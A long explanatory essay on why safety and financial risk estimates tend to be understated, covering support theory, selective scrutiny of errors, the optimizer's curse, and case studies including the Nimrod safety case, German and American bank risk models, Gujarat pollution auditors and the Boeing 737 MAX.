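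If ambiguity merely leads people to count the missing causes under other branches, they misjudge each branch's share but not the total. If they forget the missing causes, or trust the tree's author too much, they underestimate the total as well. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw an incomplete tree gave a lower overall probability of a starting failure than people who saw the full one. Ambiguity alone can't explain that result, which suggests that an incomplete list, whether of reactor accidents or of the risk pathways in an AI developer's risk report, can make readers underestimate the total risk.

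### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

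s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the specific possibilities within a general description, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases the description's support. Suppose a manager sees support of 2 for "the tank will leak" and 8 for "the tank will not leak", and so puts the chance of a leak at 20 percent. If the first description becomes "the tank will leak because of a broken pipe, an overfill, a collision or something else", its support might rise to 4. The judged chance would then be 33 percent, although the manager has learned nothing new about the tank.

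Doctors make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, because their list named some of the possibilities that the shorter list had left under "none of the above".

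The omission can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a patient with a fever and a headache. Twenty percent would have ordered one when the description gave sinusitis as the only example of a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 percent when it also named four more serious conditions. But higher estimates do not always change choices. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel but had no direct effect on switching from plane to train.

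Unpacking can also push estimates too high. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent instead of 100, and each average was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of students put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78 percent, and another put the chance of death at 21 percent.

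When a safety analysis relies on expert judgment, hazards missing from the list make the total risk estimate too low, but having experts judge each listed hazard separately may make it too high. A long list of small hazards could easily overstate the risk, even with a few entries missing. However, later experiments found that unpacking an event into far-fetched examples can lower its judged probability, so padding a hazard list with remote possibilities may reassure readers.

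Measured frequencies avoid this problem. If the cold store logs how often drivers overfill the tank, the resulting figure does not depend on how anyone describes the event. When analysts must rely on judgment, the wording of the question makes some difference. *Support Theory* reports that the excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. This is a reason to ask experts how many times in 1,000 demands a valve would stick instead of how likely it is to stick.

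## Motivated reasoning and selective scrutiny

Analysts also make slips, such as misplacing a decimal point or copying a failure rate from the wrong row. There is no obvious reason for these slips to lower risk estimates more often than they raise them. But if the slips that colleagues and reviewers catch before the analysis is used are mostly ones that overstate a plant's risk, most of the remaining slips will understate it.

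Suppose the cold store's owner may operate only if the estimated rate is below one deadly release in 10,000 years. An analyst mistakenly enters the frequency of overfilling as once a year instead of once in ten years, which raises the total from one release in 20,000 years to about one in 4,300. This is over the limit, so the owner asks the analysts to recheck the figures, and they find the error. If the analyst had instead entered once in a hundred years, the total would have been about one in 31,000 years, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the figures because the tank would have passed.

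The one-sided error in this example comes from selective scrutiny, or checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Nobody was dishonest, and the correction made the analysis more accurate.

### How checking makes balanced errors one-sided

Suppose 100 analyses contain an error that raises the risk estimate and another 100 contain an error that lowers it. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors that raise the estimate but only 20 percent of those that lower it, 20 analyses will still overstate the risk and 80 will still understate it.

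More generally, let u be the number of analyses that understate the risk before the review and o the number that overstate it. If reviewers catch a share c_u of the understatements and a share c_o of the overstatements, then the share of surviving errors that understate the risk is

u(1 − c_u) / [u(1 − c_u) + o(1 − c_o)].

The table applies the formula to different reviewers, always starting with 100 errors in each direction.

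| Reviewers | Overstatements caught | Understatements caught | Overstatements left | Understatements left | Share of remaining errors that understate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Distrust alarming results | 80% | 20% | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Distrust alarming results, but very thorough | 99% | 96% | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Distrust reassuring results | 20% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 20% |

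Errors tend to overstate risk when the reviewer distrusts reassuring findings. An engineer working for residents who oppose the cold store might check those findings more closely than alarming ones, and the errors left uncaught would mostly exaggerate the danger.

The share of remaining errors that understate risk depends on how many errors of each kind the reviewers miss. If overstatements and understatements are equally common at first, reviewers who catch 99 percent of overstatements and 96 percent of understatements look almost impartial, but they miss four times as many understatements as overstatements. A second review by people with the same habits makes the imbalance worse. If the first review leaves 20 overstatements and 80 understatements, and the second catches 80 percent of those overstatements and 20 percent of those understatements, 4 overstatements and 64 understatements remain.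 The share of errors that understate risk has then risen from 80 to 94 percent.

Selective scrutiny is still better than no review, since it reduced the number of analyses that understate the risk from 100 to 80. But errors that would have roughly cancelled out across many analyses no longer do. Conservatism can hide this imbalance. If cautious analysts had started with 400 overstatements and 100 understatements, the reviewers who distrust alarming results would have left 80 of each.

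Even a neutral reviewer who looks for totals that seem out of line will catch more overstatements than understatements. Both slips at the cold store changed one frequency by a factor of ten, but the other two rows of the table stayed the same. As a result, the slip that raised the frequency multiplied the total by 4.6, while the one that lowered it divided the total by only 1.6. The understatements missed for this reason are fairly small.

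### Evidence from experiments and published statistics

The 80 and 20 percent above are invented, but psychologists have found that people do check unwelcome results harder. Ditto and Lopez ran some of the best-known experiments in 1992. As Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts, they told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result. Those for whom it was bad news waited longer before accepting it.

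In another of the experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, that held unflattering information. According to Decision Science News, those who liked the student kept going in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards. An analyst who rechecks a high estimate but accepts a low one does much the same thing. However, the experiments studied volunteers, including some worried about their health, rather than engineers following a review procedure, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in safety work.

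Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence, often unknowingly, to reach a preferred conclusion. *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) concludes that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification. This requirement probably gives little protection in a safety review, because rechecking an alarming figure always seems reasonable, and every mistake the analysts find confirms that the recheck was worth doing.

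Prior beliefs can also affect how closely people examine new information, whatever they hope is true. Edwards and Smith (1996) described the influence of prior beliefs as widely accepted and set out to explain how it works. Checking surprising results harder is often sensible. If an analysis predicts a deadly release every 20 years from an ordinary ammonia tank, a typing error is more likely than a discovery, and analysts with little time should check that result first. But even when this habit is sensible, the errors that survive will tend to agree with what the analysts believed at the start, and so to understate the risk if they believed the tank was safe. Some scientists guard against this with blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking.

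Published statistics provide evidence from real work. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is "significant", and researchers usually treat it as support for their hypothesis. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from the other two numbers. For example, a t statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.07, so an article that reports it as below 0.05 wrongly presents the result as significant.

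For *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011), Bakker and Wicherts recalculated statistical results from 281 articles. Around 18 percent of the results were wrong. In about 15 percent of the articles, at least one significant result became non-significant on recalculation, or the reverse. They also found that these errors were often in line with the researchers' expectations. Selective scrutiny would produce this pattern, because a researcher who expects a significant result will look for a mistake after getting a p-value of 0.07 but not after getting 0.04.

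*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found similar problems in a much larger sample, using a computer program to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and one in eight had a mismatch large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. These large mismatches were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as non-significant. *Consistency errors in p-values reported in Spanish psychology journals* cites earlier checks outside psychology that found mismatches in 11.6 percent of results in *Nature* and 11.1 percent in the *British Medical Journal*, but those figures don't show whether the errors tended to favor significance.

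Selective scrutiny is only one possible explanation for these one-sided errors. Journals prefer significant results, so an error that hides an effect may keep a paper from being published, and some authors may round a p-value down on purpose. The psychology studies are therefore good evidence that one-sided errors get past authors and reviewers, but weaker evidence of how they arise. A similar test of safety analyses would need the early drafts and a record of every error reviewers found in them, including whether it understated or overstated risk.

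### Choosing the option with the lowest estimate

Engineers often compare several designs and build the one with the lowest estimated risk. This creates one-sided error, much as approving only the plants with low estimates does. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the estimate for a chosen option is too favourable on average, even if the estimates for all the options were unbiased.

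Imagine a company that compares two tank designs, both of which would really have 10 accidents per million years. Each analysis is equally likely to give 5 or 15, so each is right on average. There is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them gives 5, and the company then picks a design with that estimate. It ends up with an estimate of 15 only if both analyses give 15. The average estimate for the chosen design is therefore

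0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.5,

which is a quarter below the true risk. With ten such designs the average would be almost exactly 5, half the true risk. The effect disappears if the analyses share the same error. If both rely on one set of corrosion data, and so are always too high or too low together, the chosen estimate averages 10.

This holds even if some designs are safer than others. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the safest design, which is right on average. The true risk of the chosen design can't be lower than the true risk of the safest one. On average, then, the lowest estimate can't exceed the true risk of the design the company builds, and it will usually be lower.

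*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for errors that follow a bell curve. The last column below converts these results to risk estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten, which is modest given how widely teams disagreed in the benchmark exercises.

| Equally safe designs compared | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate, in standard deviations | Typical understatement of the risk |
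|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 times |
| 4 | 1.03 | 11 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 times |

Real differences between the designs reduce the effect. If each of three designs is ten times as dangerous as the next safest, the typical understatement falls from 7 times to about 3.5. Smith and Winkler's article originally gave a figure equivalent to 1.7. They corrected it in 2007, after an outside consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out an error in their simulation. The error had made the effect they were reporting look smaller, so authors also overlook mistakes that don't suit them.

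The effect is largest when the options are equally good, as they always are when several analyses describe the same plant. Suppose the cold store's owner commissions three independent studies and submits the one with the lowest risk estimate. With errors of the size in the table, that estimate will typically be seven times too low. The owner has a financial motive to do this, but an analyst makes the same error by trying three reasonable models and keeping the most reassuring one in the sincere belief that it is the best. A regulator who always used the highest of three estimates would overstate the risk by the same factor.

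Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a starting estimate, much like the correction towards a reference class. If the designs share a starting estimate and the analyses are equally reliable, the ranking stays the same, so the company should still build the design with the lowest estimate but expect more accidents than that estimate implies. Ben-Haim accepts that this removes the bias, but asks where the company would get the probabilities for the calculation.

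### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The British government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

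The Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the process was "fatally undermined" by a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

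Believing the Nimrod was safe, the people preparing its safety case looked for old design documents to demonstrate this when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". One of these was hazard H73, a fire risk at the hot air duct, which the project team later classed as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader said afterwards that it had graded an explosion there as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods knew that the safety case existed, so they had little chance to contradict it.

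Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the air force began to use the Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s. For much of the thirty years, therefore, the most likely cause of the fire was absent or rarer. The record also contained warnings. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and in November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod.

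Other failures contributed. The review describes rushed work, budget cuts and poor management, and found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. Any of these might have concealed the fire risk even if everyone had begun with an open mind. Investigators examined this safety case only because the aircraft exploded, so we can't infer from it how many others started from the same belief.

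*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeated the Nimrod Review's complaint that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because they argued that equipment was safe without examining why it might be unsafe. The review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. Haddon-Cave says the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

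### Leveson's criticism of safety cases and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, in which someone who has to argue for a fixed conclusion tends to seek evidence for it and ignore evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* adds that the temptation grows if engineers write the argument after finishing the design, when they face more pressure to show that the system is safe.

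In a 2014 message to a mailing list on system safety, Leveson argued that confirmation bias does not arise when a regulator prescribes a specific process, because the people following it do not select what to tell the regulator. That seems too strong. A prescribed test prevents an engineer from leaving out an inconvenient experiment, but the engineer still has to decide whether a bad result comes from a real fault or a broken sensor, and may repeat a test more readily after a bad result than after a good one.

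In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, who helped develop the British safety case system for offshore oil platforms as a regulator, defends safety cases and accuses Leveson of relying too heavily on the Nimrod, a badly flawed example. Wilkinson argues that prescriptive rules also start from a conclusion, which is that anyone who follows them will be safe. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the people who write a standard presumably have some argument that following it makes a system safe, but they generally do not record it, which makes it hard for others to check it for errors.

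Wilkinson's main answer to confirmation bias is that British and Australian regulators challenge each offshore safety case rigorously. The selective-scrutiny model supports this answer. Suppose the owner's reviewers distrust alarming results and leave 20 overstatements and 80 understatements of risk. If a regulator who distrusts reassuring ones then catches 20 percent of the overstatements and 80 percent of the understatements, 16 of each remain. The two reviews, with their opposite biases, have removed most of the errors and left the rest balanced. But this works only if the regulator examines the argument itself. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process instead of the substance, and such an audit would not remove any of the 80 understatements.

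*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* proposes that writers challenge a safety case as they write it. Each time they add a layer of claims, they must identify and deal with possible objections before continuing, and an independent reviewer examines the finished case. In the paper's insulin pump example, the writers treat the statement that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" as a claim to test. Working this way should help with objections the writers can think of, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that they will miss others, which makes the independent reviewer the more important safeguard.

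In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) take a middle position. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but reject the premise that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development. They also consider the evidence that safety cases improve safety poor, and note that researchers have not shown whether most other safety activities work either. Neither Leveson nor the defenders of safety cases can therefore point to a measured difference in how often the two approaches understate risk.

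## Assessors who gain from a low estimate

Selective scrutiny can make errors one-sided even when nobody profits from the result, but often somebody does. The owner of the cold store, for example, hires the analysts and would have to pay for another safeguard if their estimate came out above the limit. Economists have measured how such arrangements affect risk estimates, mainly in banking and pollution control, where researchers can compare the estimates with the outcomes within a year or so.

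### Sincere and deliberate understatement

Some people who gain from a low figure report a number they know is wrong, while others come to believe the number that suits them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments on such sincere beliefs. Pairs of students read the same file about a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award and could earn a small bonus for a close guess.

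When students knew their roles before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the driver. The gap was only about $7,000 when they learned their roles after reading it. The students had no reason to lie, because their guesses were private and they were paid for accuracy. The bias even cost them money, since pairs who failed to settle had to pay legal costs. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading the evidence. An analyst who knows which answer the client wants before opening the plant's records is in much the same position as the students who knew their roles from the start.

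A fine may deter an assessor who lies about a figure but will have little effect on one who believes it. In the bargaining experiments, warning students about the bias did not reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case did, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. The students bargained over small sums, so the experiments show that sincere bias exists but not how large it would be in a safety analysis.

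### Banks that rate their own borrowers

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like. Under international rules called Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank needed, so a low estimate saved the bank money.

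Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, took advantage of the slow introduction of these rules. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach, and they moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimate and others for which its estimate had no effect on capital. Many companies also borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under each system, so both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the coming year.

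Risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when capital requirements depended on them. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. Where capital depended on the estimate, banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8 percent between 2008 and 2012, but the actual rate was between 2.1 and 3.0 percent in every year. Where capital did not depend on the estimate, the predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession at the start of the period can't explain this difference, since both groups of loans went through it. Poor modelling in the usual sense can't explain it either. Supervisors had approved the models that determined capital, and these were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers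 would default, even though the default rates they produced were too low overall.

Behn and colleagues also sorted the loans into four equal groups by reported risk. The last two columns of the table show how much capital a bank would need for each €100 of unsecured lending, based first on its own estimates and then on the actual default rates.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital using bank's estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
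|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. Behn and colleagues point out that the understatement is greatest among the safest borrowers, where it saves the most capital because the requirement rises most steeply with risk. Some of this pattern would appear without any incentive, because the group with the lowest estimates will always include many that are low by mistake, as do the estimates for plants that pass a safety limit. But honest mistakes would also have made the highest group's estimates too high, and even those were too low. The comparison of two banks lending to one company doesn't have this problem,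 so its figure of 22 to 29 percent better measures the incentive's effect.

Banks short of capital had more to gain, and they gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. The banks with the most capital instead gave estimates that were too high.

The evidence is mixed on whether the banks were lying. They charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, about 8.8 percent on average compared with 7.9 percent on the others, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew these loans were risky. Supervisors did not see the interest rates. However, banks did not cut their existing estimates when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the understatement came mostly from new loans. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a company's managers or prospects, which could be used in the models but which nobody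 could verify.

The low estimates may also have a more innocent explanation. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the best terms and will tend to win the loan. Its estimate will then be too low on average, even if every model is unbiased. Choosing the design with the lowest estimated risk leads to a similar error. Behn and colleagues accept that this effect may have contributed, but think the interest rates show that the banks knew about the risk. If so, the understatement was at least partly deliberate, though the interest rates cover a small part of the sample and the researchers had to infer them from other records.

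Groups of American banks often share a single large loan, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied fifteen banks and more than 7,500 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. The banks' average estimates ranged from 25 percent below the median to 69 percent above it.

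Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of default risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was on average 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital were as much as one percentage point below those from banks with plenty. The pattern also held within each bank over time, so it does not simply reflect some banks being bolder than others. The pattern was weaker for publicly traded companies, which outsiders know more about and banks have less discretion in assessing.

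Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so their study can't show whose estimates were right. The banks with little capital could have been accurate and the rest too cautious. But the low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. Some of the banks were still testing the new system, and their estimates did not yet affect how much capital they had to hold, so the full effect of the incentive may be stronger than these figures imply.

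The two studies differ on where the understatement is worst. The German banks understated risk most for safe borrowers, while the American banks with little capital understated it most for risky ones. Both groups of researchers cite the same curve linking risk to capital. Those studying the German banks argue that a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital, while those studying the American banks argue that a high estimate needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. If one incentive can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence for it. The better evidence is that estimates fall when capital depends on them and when capital is scarce.

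Not every bank responds in this way. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks that had rated the same loans. The banks disagreed widely, but only a few gave default probabilities that were systematically high or low, and for most of them the differences appeared random.

An error of 22 to 29 percent is tiny compared with the thousandfold disagreements between teams of chemical plant analysts. But supervisors had to approve each bank's models, and enough borrowers default each year for anyone with the data to check the estimates. Both protections are weaker for a plant expected to have one accident in a million years. An analyst could understate that risk by a factor of ten without later records revealing it.

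### Trading risk before and during the financial crisis

Banks also estimate how much they might lose on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, the daily loss a bank expects to exceed on one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply a version of this figure by at least three to set the capital requirement, so a low estimate again saves money. But this estimate is much easier to test than most, because every trading day gives a new result. In a quarter with 63 trading days, a bank's losses should exceed an accurate estimate 0.63 times on average.

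The early evidence went against the idea that banks understate their risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared large American banks' risk estimates with their daily trading results and found the estimates too high on average. Manganelli's *Comments* (2001) on an earlier version of the paper summarised the two main problems as estimates that were "too conservative" and large losses that came in clusters. One cause of the high estimates was that the trading results included customer fees, which made losses smaller and rarer than they would have been from price movements alone, so the models looked more cautious than they were. Manganelli added another possible cause, that supervisors penalised banks for estimates that were too low but not for ones that were too high.

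Later researchers could include the financial crisis in their data. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The banks' losses exceeded their stated figures an average of 0.54 times per quarter, slightly less often than the 0.63 expected. On this measure the banks overstated their risk a little on average, but the rate varied widely.

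| Period | Average breaches per quarter | Compared with the expected 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | One seventh |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 2.4 times |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | About a quarter |

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same reversal. Banks' VaR estimates were highly conservative before the crisis, but during it losses exceeded them too often and in clusters. The studies of calm and turbulent years therefore don't contradict each other. Most of the estimates were too high, but the serious errors were understatements, and they came when banks had the least capital to absorb them.

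Markets moved so violently in 2008 that even models built in good faith would have failed. To separate the effect of incentives from that of market turmoil, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and accounted for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, more than twice the usual number. A bank that takes more risk should raise its stated figure to match, so extra risk-taking alone should not produce extra breaches. The effect was stronger at banks that traded more and in periods when the whole financial system was under strain.

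A threshold in the rules provided another test. Supervisors count a bank's breaches over the past year. Up to four bring no penalty, but a fifth brings closer supervision and a higher multiplier, which can rise from three to four. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to avoid a fifth breach than a sixth, because the fifth triggers much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had nearly five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of that gap may arise because banks with five recent breaches probably have worse models and face more volatile markets. But the link between low capital and later breaches was also stronger just above the threshold, which is harder to explain without the difference in incentives.

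The penalty is weaker than it looks. Suppose a bank sets its figure about 12 percent too low. If its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the figure on 2 percent of days instead of 1 percent. In a year of 250 trading days, it has a 44 percent chance of escaping the penalty by having four breaches or fewer, while an accurate bank has an 11 percent chance of being penalised through bad luck. The dishonest bank also benefits immediately, so if it needs capital this quarter, it may accept the risk of a penalty next year.

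### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Using outside assessors may do little to remedy this bias if the firm being assessed chooses and pays them, as it does in much of financial auditing and product certification. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

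Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator, which could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

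The trial covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Towards the end of the trial, engineers made unannounced checks on both groups. Under the old system, 56 percent of the engineers' readings met the legal limits, but auditors reported that about 85 percent did. Auditors had therefore falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The reforms cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, to about 5 percent.

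The difference was even greater for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of factories above the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent. The auditors placed 73 percent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where the engineers found 19 percent. A reading just below the limit let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. A cluster of estimates slightly under a limit is therefore a warning sign. Honest owners who spend only as much on safety as they must could also produce such a cluster, but the engineers' readings ruled out that explanation in Gujarat.

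Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported violations more often at the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest or more skilful auditors. Most of the false reporting in Gujarat disappeared once the auditors' pay no longer depended on the factory, which fits deliberate understatement better than sincere belief. Other researchers, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't be impartial even if they try, and that may be true of some accountants.

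The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the old system unreliable, so the 29 percent is probably higher than the figure for outside auditing in general. The trial is still the clearest evidence that payment causes understatement, because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random.

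The factories responded as well. Those under the reformed system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a flight control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

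Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with a procedure they already knew. The usual allowance was about four seconds. Because they counted on the pilot as a reliable last safeguard, engineers could rate the failure as less than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify a system that relied on one sensor at a time.

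The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, but had not reproduced the sensor fault that could cause it. That fault also set off several other warnings at once, which the crews who crashed had to interpret while MCAS pushed the nose down. They did not react as Boeing's assessment had assumed. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency.

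Boeing had strong reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Treating MCAS as a serious new hazard would have made such training more likely. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did certification work said they had perceived undue pressure.

The incentive's share of the error is harder to determine. The assumption that pilots respond promptly was common in the industry, and FAA guidance allowed it, so an engineer with nothing to gain might have made it too. The failure to pass on the test pilot's result looks worse, although the committee read the documents after two crashes, when it was clear which ones mattered. Like the Nimrod safety case, this is a single failure, so we can't use it to estimate how often delegated assessments understate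 risk.

The FAA's response to the first crash shows that a high estimate may also not change a decision. In December 2018, the agency estimated that if MCAS was not corrected, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

### When a high estimate pays

Owners also lose money when accidents happen, which gives them a reason to want accurate estimates. Suppose the cold store's true rate is one deadly release in 2,000 years, and an extra safeguard costing £100,000 would prevent nearly all of them. Without it, the chance of a release over ten years is 0.5 percent. If a release would cost the owner £50 million, the expected loss is £250,000, and the owner should want an honest estimate and buy the safeguard. But if the company is worth £5 million and would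 go bankrupt, the owner's expected loss is only £25,000, and the owner gains from a low estimate that avoids the purchase. Liability gives weak protection against accidents that are too large for the company to pay for, or that are likely to happen after the manager has left.

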